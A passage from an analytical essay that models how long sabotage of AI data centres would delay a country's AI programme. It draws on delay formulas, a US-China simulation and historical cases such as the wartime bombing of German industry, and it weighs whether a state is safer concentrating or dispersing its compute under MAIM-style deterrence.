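After a loss of 50%, *r* starts at 0.71. A year later the country has 2.8 units of compute instead of 3.3, so *r* has risen to 0.92, and after another year it is 0.98.

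At any moment the programme falls behind by 1 − *r* months per month. Adding this up from the day of the loss onwards gives the total delay in years:

*D* = ∫₀^∞ (1 − *r*(*t*)) d*t* = (2 / ln 3.3) × [1 − *s* − ln(2 / (1 + *s*))],

where *s* = √(1 − *f*) is the pace just after the loss. With *f* = 0.5, *s* is 0.707 and the bracket comes to 0.293 − 0.158 = 0.135. Multiplying by 2 / ln 3.3, which is 1.675, gives 0.225 years, or 2.7 months.

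If growth restarts from the smaller base, the country has (1 − *f*) × 3.3^*t*. It reaches every planned level of compute late by the same time *L*, where (1 − *f*) × 3.3^*L* = 1, so

*L* = −ln(1 − *f*) / ln 3.3.

For a loss of 50% this is 0.58 years, or 7 months. The result does not depend on the research elasticity, because it concerns only compute.

The two right-hand columns measure slightly different things. The delay with continued replacement is the number of months of normal research the country loses. It is probably too high, because compute keeps growing and the country can later do a month of today's research in less than a month. Gan's formula allows for this by making the difficulty of the work depend on the capability already reached, not on the date. Under the formula, if new chips arrive as planned, losing half the compute would delay a capability due in a year by 1.4 months,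 and losing 90% would delay it by 2.9 months. If growth restarted from the smaller base, the delays would be 3.4 months and nearly 14 months. For capabilities due later, the delay shrinks towards zero with continued replacement and rises towards the figures in the last column without it.

Whitfill and colleagues' estimates give a similar answer for a permanent halving of training compute. With the same algorithms, a model would have about 73% of the time horizon it would otherwise have had, a setback of about three months at the historical rate of doubling. Less compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and once that had taken full effect, the horizon would be about 54% of what it would otherwise have been, a setback of about six months.

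### Why replacement matters so much

On either measure, a country that loses half its compute and regrows from the smaller base ends up further behind than one that loses 90% but keeps installing chips on schedule. Even if a country lost every chip, the first formula would give a delay of just over six months. At 3.3-fold annual growth, 70% of the compute the country will have in a year has not arrived yet. No country would keep to its installation schedule after such a loss, but the result shows that a one-off loss matters little as long as the supply of chips continues.

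The outcome would probably fall between the two cases. Existing chips earn the revenue that pays for new ones, investors may hesitate to rebuild a destroyed campus, and that campus may have been where the next chips were to go. But the chip factories could be undamaged, and their customers would still want to buy. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of compute in 2026 and notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The country is therefore unlikely to get extra chips quickly to replace those it lost, so the case in which chips arrive as planned is close to the best it can expect.

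Slower growth also lengthens every delay. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the delays in the table would be about a quarter longer, and losing 90% without full replacement would put compute 29 months behind.

China would probably find it harder to replace lost compute than the United States would. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If China's compute only doubled each year, losing half of it would set China back 4.7 months if replacement continued, or leave its compute a full year behind if replacement stopped.

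### Halts and repeated losses

Halting installations can set a country's compute back as much as destroying a large part of the stock. If a country keeps all its chips but installs no new ones for six months, then resumes its old rate of growth, its compute ends up six months behind. Losing 45% of its compute and regrowing from the rest would cause the same lag. A one-year halt is equivalent to losing 70%.

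If a country loses compute and also stops installing new chips, the two delays add up. Suppose it loses 15% of its compute, installs nothing for six months, and then resumes growth from the smaller base. It would be 7.6 months behind, with six months due to the halt and 1.6 to the destroyed chips. A government that stopped work at every site for safety inspections after an attack could therefore cause a longer delay than the attack itself.

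Repeated losses lower the growth rate, which makes them more like the slowdowns that Whitfill and colleagues studied. If a country lost 15% of its compute every year and regrew from the remainder, its compute would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, and it would fall another 1.6 months behind each year. Under their proportionality rule, time horizon would double about every eight months instead of every seven. Growth would stop altogether only if the country lost 70% of its compute every year. If new chips kept arriving on schedule despite the losses, each annual loss of 15% would set the country back only about three quarters of a month.

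### A simulation of the United States and China

One published simulation applies a more detailed version of this reasoning to the two leading AI powers. It sets a target level of effective compute, such as the amount needed for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or for superintelligence. It then projects each country's compute and uses a separate model of software progress to estimate how quickly that compute would improve algorithms. The delay is how much later a country reaches the target when the projection is run again with some of its compute removed.

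The simulation bases its growth in world compute on Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year because its share of the total would also rise. The distribution of compute between sites comes from Epoch AI's data. China starts with 14% of world compute. Its share falls to 9% by the time of the loss because the simulation assumes the United States will have closed some of the routes by which China imports, smuggles or remotely uses advanced chips.

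The scenarios differ in how much compute a country loses, whether the supply of new chips falls too, and whether the losses continue.

| What the country loses | Effect on the date of the target |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Most of the supply of new chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the loss comes late |
| Both together | A similar peak, with less decline for later losses |
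| Both, and then 90% of the new compute that still arrives each month | The longest delay |

In the simulated scenarios, losing compute in the last year of superintelligence's development delayed it by at most three years. The simulation's author roughly estimates that extensive attacks on compute would cause a delay of one to five years, and concludes that they could delay a determined country's progress but not prevent it.

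These results have the same cause as the gap in the worked example. If the country loses only existing chips, its growing supply soon makes the loss small by comparison. If the supply itself falls, the loss grows along with the compute the country would have had. Timing matters because a country close to its target has already installed most of the chips it needs, so interrupting its supply delays it little.

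The simple formula even comes close to the three-year maximum. A country that loses 90% of its compute, and then 90% of everything it adds, stays at a tenth of its planned level. At Dean's growth rate of 2.25, its compute is 34 months behind plan. The match is partly luck. In the simulation's most severe scenario, the supply of chips also falls, which leaves even less compute, but faster software progress makes up some of the difference.

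### Testing the simulation's assumptions

Dean's forecast of compute has held up well so far. It projected a cumulative 18 million H100e by the end of 2025 and 40 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that chips totaling about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, and its growth rate implies that roughly 40 million are in operation now. If anything, recent growth has been slightly faster than Dean's average rate, which would shorten the delays.

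The assumption that a country would stick to its building plans is harder to defend. The simulation's write-up acknowledges that investors and insurers would be wary of paying for new data centres after an attack, and treats the results as those of a country whose government supplies whatever money is needed. Supplying that money would be a policy choice. A government might instead decide that a war over AI was not worth continuing, in which case the delay could last much longer than in the simulation.

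The model of software progress matters just as much. It includes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research speed up the creation of better ones. Progress near the end is then so fast that even a few surviving chips can produce large advances. Whitfill and colleagues assume that such runaway progress does not happen, so in their model a lasting fall in the growth of compute would cause delays that kept lengthening. No data on AI systems that have automated most of their own development directly supports either view.

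In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress in AI. The paper is a broader critique of MAIM as a form of deterrence and does not model lost compute numerically, so its agreement with the simulation adds little evidence about how long a delay would last.

### Giving the leader what is left

In some versions of the simulation, the government responds to a loss by giving the leading company 90% of the surviving compute and of all later additions. The company then stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This almost cancels the delay from losing both existing chips and much of the new supply. If the attack reduces only the supply of new chips, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

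At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, about 15% of the 12 million operating in the United States. By a rough calculation, if the government could have given OpenAI nine tenths of whatever compute survived an attack, the company would have had less than before only if the country had lost more than 84% of its total. About half of OpenAI's compute was serving the public, so if the company had put everything it received into research, its research would have had less compute than before only after a loss of more than about 92%.

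In practice, the obstacles to moving work between sites would make such a transfer much less complete. If a government could transfer only half of what survived, the threshold for OpenAI's total compute would fall from 84% to 71%, which is still a huge loss. However, a government could make the same transfer without being attacked, so part of the time it recovered would be time it could have gained anyway, with the same loss to everyone else who used the chips.

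*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper on China from the American think tank CSIS, argues that a country can reach the critical mass for frontier training with far less compute than its rival, as long as it can bring enough chips together. If the United States lost 90% of its compute today, it would still have around 3 million H100e, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. China had about 2 million then, so the same loss would have left it 200,000. That is enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks, but it would leave little for experiments during the run. CSIS also expects single models to need millions of chips by 2030 if training runs keep growing, though Kaplan's figures for recent Claude models make that look less likely.

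### When AI does the research

Automating AI research could make it more sensitive to a loss of compute, because the AI systems doing the work would also run on chips. In the estimate for OpenAI, labour has about two thirds of the weight in producing better algorithms and compute has one third. While people do the research, losing chips reduces the experiments they can run but not the labour. If AI systems did all the research, the same loss would reduce both, and the elasticity of research output with respect to compute could rise from a third to one.

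The next table repeats the calculation for continued replacement at 3.3-fold growth with different elasticities.

| Research elasticity | Pace after a 50% loss | Total delay after a 50% loss | Total delay after a 90% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 79% | 1.8 months | 3.8 months |
| One half | 71% | 2.7 months | 5.3 months |
| One | 50% | 5.0 months | 9.0 months |

The rise might be smaller than this, because a developer could choose what to protect. Dean projected that by late 2027 the leading company would use 5 to 10% of its compute to run its AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and another 20% to generate training data. A company that lost 90% of its compute could keep nearly all of those AI researchers running but would then have almost no compute left to test their ideas. It is unclear whether they could make progress by thinking harder about fewer experiments. The five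 researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiments to remain a bottleneck.

Faster research also means that a rival could advance further during each month of delay. In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A rival could therefore cover half the scale during a three-month delay at the end, compared with about a tenth during an average three months of the earlier period. This acceleration does not change how much accumulated research the delayed country needs, because reaching a given capability raises the productivity term *φ*(*F*) by the same amount whenever it happens.

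If software improvement could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, a lasting shortage of compute would not permanently limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility, often called a software-only singularity. A loss of compute could still delay the start of this process and slow it afterwards. But once each algorithmic improvement brought the next one sooner, even a country with a tenth of its planned compute would see its progress keep accelerating.

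### When only the leader loses compute

In the worked example, the whole country shares the loss, but damage to a campus falls first on whoever uses it. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus held about 4% of American compute and 39% of Anthropic's. With continued replacement at 3.3-fold growth, a 4% loss delays research by 0.2 months, while a 39% loss delays it by about two months. If Anthropic had been the national leader and nobody had lent it chips, losing the campus could have delayed the country's frontier ten times as long as the national share suggests.

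A second company close behind the leader limits the national delay, as Birch did in the invented example of Ash and Birch. The national delay is the smaller of the leader's own delay and the second company's lag behind the leader's original schedule. If the leader would be two months late, an unharmed rival one month behind that schedule cuts the national delay to one month, but a rival five months behind doesn't shorten it.

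That limit holds only if the second company keeps to its schedule. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader, has less compute, and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower with the leader's compute and no need to copy closes the same gap in 4.4 months rather than six, because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress.

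Gan modelled rival countries, and chose the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Companies in one country may learn from each other faster, since they hire each other's staff and use many of the same suppliers. But the comparison shows that the second company's compute can matter more than how far behind the leader it appears to be. A rival that is six months behind and does its own research is a much better backup than one that is equally far behind but mostly follows the leader.

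A second company close behind the leader also gives a country less protection if both rent space on the same campus. Suppose the second company is one month behind, and losing the campus delays the leader by two months and the second company by three. The leader still reaches the next advance first, so the country's frontier is delayed by the full two months. A government that moved the second company's chips to the leader would also remove this protection, but the leader would recover faster.

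## What have attacks on concentrated and dispersed industries achieved?

No attack on a frontier training campus is publicly known, so every estimate of the delay one would cause comes from a model. The closest real case is Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026. Earlier wars offer longer records of one side attacking an industry for months or years while the other repaired it, dispersed it or found ways to do without its products. German arms production survived the bombing of ball-bearing plants, but German fuel production collapsed, although both ball bearings and fuel came from a small number of large plants.

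### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military; the strikes were not meant to slow an AI programme.

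The strikes took two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region offline, and basic computing, storage and database services failed in the region. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and blamed a regional IT disruption, though The Stack notes that the bank did not name Amazon. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the wider disruption to simultaneous damage at several sites, which standard cloud redundancy could not handle. Zones protect customers against accidents, but the risk from an attack can't be estimated from the odds of two accidents coinciding, because an attacker chooses what to hit. A customer in the UAE that kept its backups in Bahrain, the nearest other country with an Amazon region, would have had both copies in the war zone.

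Customers with copies further away recovered quickly. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its operations to other Amazon regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Tom's Hardware reported during a truce in the spring that some work in the UAE region continued normally, but that Amazon had urged customers to leave and suspended billing. By September most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

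The buildings have taken far longer to restore. Amazon warned within two days that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April the failure of a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon first publicly gave up on data on 15 September, when it announced that it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that work continued on the other two. Amazon gave no date for reopening either region and promised its next update on Bahrain for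 early 2027.

A model of delay needs to separate the time to move work (overnight for Careem) from the time to repair buildings (more than six months for Amazon). The work could move quickly because Amazon had spare capacity elsewhere. The company planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, and the Gulf regions must have been only a small part of its capacity. A bank's app also needs few machines. A developer that lost half a million H100e would have trouble finding as many free chips anywhere, so the Gulf case is weak evidence about how soon frontier research could resume. It does show that even a cloud company with ample money can fail to reopen damaged sites for more than six months while the war around them continues.

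### The effect on Gulf campuses

The attacks came while the UAE was building one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the original plan for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Work on the first gigawatt will continue at the original site with extra protection, and officials are considering putting some later facilities underground.

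G42, the Emirati company in charge, replied that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs and completion dates. Even if the reports are right, the result might not be very dispersed, since splitting the remaining four gigawatts evenly among four sites would still put a one-gigawatt campus at each.

Investors and tenants have given mixed signals. Pure Data Centre Group, a data centre developer, paused its planned investments in the Middle East. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. In November, however, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi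 partnerships across energy, government, investment* reports (Lee, 2026). The missing lease may therefore reflect a slow negotiation as much as fear of another attack. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the analysts who compared data centre economics in ten countries, expects physical attacks on data centres to become more common and to spread beyond the Middle East, according to Kahn (2026).

### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

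In 1943 about half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. Most machines with turning parts need bearings, so Allied planners expected damage to these plants to slow all German arms production. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) later checked what had happened, with a staff of more than a thousand who inspected German factories, collected their records and questioned the people who had run them.

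American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943, and in September its plants made 35% as many bearings as before the raid. If the rest of the industry kept producing at its usual rate, Germany had lost about a third of its bearing supply. A second raid in October again caused severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

During the pause, the German government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials, and he began to disperse the bearing industry. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on substantial stocks. Machine tools had also survived much better than the buildings around them. Despite further raids, bearing production returned to its pre-attack level by the autumn of 1944, about a year after the first attack. The Survey's investigators found no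 evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, said after the war that continuous attacks on the bearing plants would have critically weakened arms production within two months and stopped it within four. Nobody can test that estimate, but it is compatible with the Survey's findings, since the stocks were finite and the four-month pause gave Germany time to reorganise. Schweinfurt therefore shows that an industry can lose much of its output for months without hurting its customers if they have enough in reserve and the attacker stays away, but not that a concentrated industry is safe.

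### What dispersal cost the aircraft industry

Germany's aircraft factories were already spread around the country when the Allies began a sustained attack on them in the summer of 1943. The government then divided production into smaller units at more sites, which interrupted the work. The air force accepted 1,050 of its two main single-engine fighter models in July 1943 and 560 in December, a fall of 47%. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributes part of the fall to the dispersal programme and part to bad weather, which held up the acceptance flights. It does not separate these effects from the bomb damage, so dispersal's share of the fall is unknown.

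In late February 1944 and the weeks that followed, the Allies hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, but the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the attacks on the plants. The factories had idle machinery and stocks of parts. Speer's ministry took over production and finished dividing it into small units that were hard to destroy. Quality and the supply of spare parts may have suffered, though witnesses disagreed.

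An industry can grow under attack and still produce far less than it otherwise would have, and Germany had planned to raise fighter output anyway. Delay should be measured against the plan, as it should be for AI, but the Survey's summary does not give the planned output. The extra aircraft were also of limited use to Germany because only a minority appeared in combat. Although dispersal had protected the factories, a petrol shortage in January 1945 virtually ended production of all aircraft except jets.

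### The collapse of synthetic oil

Germany had little crude oil. It made most of its fuel in 13 large synthetic plants, while three newer ones contributed a small amount, and these plants were its only source of aviation petrol. The Allies began attacking them in May 1944 and had hit every major one by July. The Survey's production figures, in tons a month, show how quickly output fell.

| 1944 | All synthetic fuel | Aviation petrol |
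|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 316,000 | 175,000 |
| June | 107,000 | Not given |
| July | Not given | 30,000 |
| September | 17,000 | 5,000 |

By September, synthetic fuel output had fallen by 95% and aviation petrol by 97%. Production recovered a little in November and December but stayed far below its old level.

Germany responded much as it had at Schweinfurt, giving another official overriding priority for workers and materials. The official used as many as 350,000 people to repair the plants, disperse them and build new ones underground. But a synthetic oil plant was a single vast installation that engineers could not break up as they had aircraft production. The dispersal and underground programmes were still incomplete when the war ended.

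Repairs were fast. At Leuna, the largest plant, several thousand workers restored partial production about ten days after the first attack. But the Allies kept bombing the plant, and it recovered less after each attack.

| Attacks on Leuna in 1944 | Highest output recorded afterwards, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 28 May | 75%, in early July |
| 7 July | 53%, on 19 July |
| 20 July | 35%, on 27 July |
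| Seven attacks from 28 July to 7 October | 28%, on 20 November |
| Six more in November and December | 15%, from January 1945 |

Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. It took 22 attacks to keep it that low, so a single raid would have achieved very little. The plant was back at three quarters of capacity less than six weeks after the second attack.

From May 1944 Germany used more fuel than it produced, and within six months its reserves were practically gone. The air force cut pilot training, and tank units ran out of petrol in the field. The damage also spread to industries that depended on the oil plants. Synthetic rubber production fell to about a sixth of its wartime peak, partly because the rubber factories needed gas from those plants.

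Bearing production survived and oil production failed partly because only the bearing industry could disperse, but the Allies also tried much harder against oil. According to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*, they made 651 attacks on oil targets and dropped 208,566 tons of bombs. That is about 17 times the tonnage dropped on the bearing plants. The oil campaign also came later, when the German air force could no longer resist much. If the Allies had attacked the bearing plants as persistently, Speer's forecast might have come true.

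### Ukraine's power stations

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's electricity system was built around large, mostly Soviet-era power stations. Russia seized the biggest, the six-gigawatt nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, that March and began a sustained campaign against the rest of the system in October. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in June 2024 that Russian strikes had destroyed nine gigawatts of generating capacity. That was half of the previous winter's peak demand.

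Ukraine decided to replace some of this capacity with smaller generators in many places. Zelensky announced plans for up to a gigawatt of new gas-fired capacity in 2024 and four more in the following years. Ukraine's solar industry association estimates that companies and households also added about 0.8 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024 and 1.5 in 2025.

Nine gigawatts of capacity can come from 30 units of 300 megawatts or 900 units of 10 megawatts. Losing one of the smaller units hardly matters, and destroying it may cost the attacker more than replacing it costs the owner. But Ukraine's new capacity has been much too small to replace what it lost, and solar panels produce little in winter, when demand peaks. Severe blackouts returned in the winter of 2025–26.

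Imports helped to cover the gap. Ukraine connected its grid to the European Union's soon after the invasion, and by the end of 2024 it could import up to 2.1 gigawatts. That was nearly as much as the two years of new solar capacity, and far more dependable on a winter evening. Small generators also still need power lines to share their output, and Russia has damaged the network as well as the power stations. The Ukrainian case therefore supports dispersal as a way to limit each loss, but gives little reason to think a country can disperse fast enough once attacks have begun.

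### How AI compute compares

Much of the difference between these outcomes comes from whether the victim had stockpiles or substitutes, how long repairs took, and how often the attacker struck again.

| Case | Stocks | Substitutes | Repair time | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in the Gulf | Backups, for most customers | Amazon's other regions | More than six months, with some data lost for good | Several strikes in 2026 |
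| German ball bearings | Substantial | Other types of bearing | About a year to full output | Two raids in 1943, then a four-month pause |
| German synthetic oil | Gone within six months | Very few | Days or weeks to partial output | 22 attacks on the largest plant |
| Ukrainian electricity | Almost none | Imports and small generators | Often years for a large power station | Every year since 2022 |
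| US frontier AI compute | Saved models and chips on order | Chips now serving customers or other companies | One to several years for a gigawatt campus | No case yet |

AI compute is most like electricity in that it can't be stockpiled, so research would slow on the day computing power was lost. German arms factories, by contrast, could use bearings already in a warehouse. However, a short interruption does less harm to research than to a power grid, because an experiment can usually wait until next month. A developer with copies of its models in other places would also keep most of what its past computing produced.

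Chips on order would serve much as Germany's stocks did, because they would arrive after an attack and replace lost chips. They are a larger buffer than any of the wartime industries had. Germany's annual aircraft acceptances grew about 1.6-fold a year between 1942 and 1944, helped by idle factories. The world's AI compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, though that growth would help much less if the attacks also interrupted the supply of chips.

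Substitution is the response AI developers are best placed to make, and its closest precedent is a side effect of the oil campaign. The synthetic oil plants were also Germany's largest source of nitrogen, which was used in both explosives and fertiliser. As supplies fell, the government kept explosives production going by taking nitrogen away from farmers. Agriculture had received 54% of the supply in 1943–44, but its allocation for the following year was first cut and then abolished. A developer that moved chips from its customers to its researchers would be making a similar substitution. This works only while the lower-priority users still have supplies to give up. By the end of 1944 farmers had almost none, and explosives production fell too. AI developers would also have less spare capacity elsewhere than German industry did, because the chip shortage keeps most machines busy, whereas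 many German factories ran only one shift a day for most of the war.

Repair is a bigger problem for AI. Workers at Leuna restarted a damaged plant within days, while Amazon had still not finished its repairs after more than six months. German manufacturers could also move surviving machine tools from a ruined factory to another building. Surviving chips could in principle be moved too, but they need a building with enough power and cooling, and such buildings are scarce. Software can split a training run between sites, which no engineer could do with an oil plant, but the sites have to exist already. A country that waited for the first attack before spreading its compute would be in Ukraine's position, not the German aircraft industry's.

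The Allies had to return to Leuna because it kept restarting, but an attacker would not need to revisit a campus that took two years to rebuild. The attacker would instead have to hit other campuses, and how many would depend on how widely the country had spread its compute. The largest American site holds about 5% of the national total, so losing it would be closer to losing a single factory than to losing Schweinfurt. Schweinfurt is a fair comparison for a developer with two fifths of its compute on one campus.

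All of these attacks took place during wars. The Allies could attack Leuna 22 times, and Russia could repeat its campaigns against Ukraine each year, because they were already at war with the countries they were attacking. MAIM relies on sabotage that stops short of war. If a government damaged one campus and the delay proved too short, it would have to decide whether to attack again, knowing that its rival might treat the second attack as the start of a war.

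## Would a state be safer concentrating its compute or dispersing it?

A government that fears sabotage has good reason to disperse its compute, because an attacker would have to damage more sites to cause the same delay and would risk being caught at each one. Concentration could make two rival states safer if it left both unable to protect a bid for superintelligence, since neither might then dare to make one. This works only if both stay vulnerable. At present, where data centres are built depends more on electricity supply than on any strategy.

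### The case for staying exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues developed their argument partly against a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" that would gather chips and top researchers in one desert compound. Satellites could easily observe the compound, and China could attack it before the project succeeded. They think this exposure can keep the peace if it is mutual. A government that expects its rivals to notice and stop a bid for dominance has less reason to start one, even without a treaty.

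The argument depends on large sites being hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling a very large machine underground would be difficult, and enlarging it later would be even harder. The lost time may matter more than the money. If a country's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a campus that was designed to hold 5% of that compute but opened four years late would hold only about 0.1%.

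Small bunkers cost much less. A bunker builder quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* says a bunker costs about twice as much as building above ground. Semafor estimates that an underground shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Fifty of them would cost less than half as much as a gigawatt campus. The cost of the shelters is therefore unlikely to stop a rich government, but slow construction and the lack of room to expand might.

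Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified data centres to missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar understandings against fortifying AI sites. They also propose putting large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

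New training methods could end this mutual exposure even if no state hardens its data centres. A defender of MAIM who writes as part of the original project addresses this problem in a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critical essay by Wildeford and Delaney. The commenter thinks states should work to stay mutually vulnerable even if AI development comes to need less compute, or less of it in one place, and that states that value this stability "might agree to centralize their compute anyways". A state could enforce some of the conditions for mutual vulnerability alone, for instance by threatening any project to build a large underground data centre, but others would need both sides' consent. The commenter concedes that a state trying to escape the arrangement would have attractive options, including dispersal, hardening, concealment and threats of all-out retaliation.

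In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its sites has less to spend on research, so the threat of sabotage slows the state even if nobody carries it out. They also argue that a state that hardens its sites and refuses inspections confirms that its intentions are hostile, which would justify a stronger response.

This argument is more convincing about bunkers than about dispersal. A vast underground data centre would look like preparation for a confrontation, but a rival could hardly infer hostile intent from rented space in ten places, since Google and OpenAI already spread their work over several sites.

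An agreement to stay concentrated would also be hard to keep, because each government would have a reason to disperse whatever the other did. A government that quietly dispersed while its rival stayed exposed would protect itself and could still threaten the rival. If its rival dispersed and it did not, it would be the only one that sabotage could stop. The parties to the ABM Treaty faced a similar temptation, and the treaty still lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. But it limited interceptors and the radars that guided them, which had little civilian use, whereas a treaty on compute would have to restrict ordinary commercial buildings.

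### Why critics doubt the threat

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear weapon is almost certain to devastate its target, whereas nobody knows how well sabotaging an AI programme would work. The developer might move training to other facilities, rebuild what it lost, or put military AI in hardened sites. A government that doubts its own sabotage will hesitate to risk a war over it, and a rival that knows this may ignore the threat. Sabotage could even provoke a nuclear response, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

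How easily a developer could recover from an attack depends on the country's other compute. A replacement campus takes so long to build that the developer's best hope is chips already running elsewhere, and a country with all its compute on one campus would have none. Dispersing compute therefore makes the criticism of MAIM that a developer could easily recover more accurate.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger sabotage. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific trigger, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave rivals time to respond.

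Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that halts its programme for fear of sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Dispersal strengthens this objection. If all of a country's compute were in one place, sabotage could end the whole programme, just as halting would. With compute at many sites, sabotage might delay the programme by only a few months, so carrying on would look much better than halting. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that races anyway, because it can push that state towards less dangerous methods.

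The American political scientist Jason Ross Arnold is more worried about mistakes. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines that American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project. It could also miss a real advance, since a new algorithm or model design doesn't show up in satellite images. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed much less computing infrastructure than American companies.

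Concentration would solve only part of this problem, because a few large campuses make it easier to estimate how many chips a country has, but not what the chips are doing or how good the resulting models are. Dozens of smaller sites could handle a training run like those behind most recent Claude models, so a rival that watched only the largest campuses could easily miss an important one. Dispersal would make monitoring harder because, as Arnold notes, intelligence agencies already have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites.

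### Do exposed sites tempt a first strike?

Arms-control theorists have long warned against weapons that are both valuable and easy to destroy. During the Cold War, some missiles in fixed silos carried ten warheads each. An attacker could hope to destroy all ten with one or two of its own warheads, so the side that fired first would gain an advantage. If both sides had such missiles, each might fire simply because it feared the other was about to. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but it never took effect.

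This warning complicates the analogy with the ABM Treaty. The treaty left most cities exposed to a counterattack, but both governments worked hard to protect the weapons that would carry it out, partly by putting them on submarines. By this reasoning, a first strike is less likely when cities are exposed but more likely when weapons are. An AI campus is like a city in that it is valuable and a rival can threaten it, but in MAIM it is also like a missile, because it is the source of the danger.

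At present, a data centre is not much like a missile as a target. A destroyed missile can't be used in a counterattack, but a country that loses a data centre still has its armed forces and cyber units. The commenter defending MAIM makes a similar point, that sabotaging a rival's AI project would not, in general, prevent the rival from sabotaging yours. Suppose two countries could each set the other back by six months. If one attacks and the other responds in kind, the gap between them stays the same, so the country that struck first has gained nothing and may have started a war.

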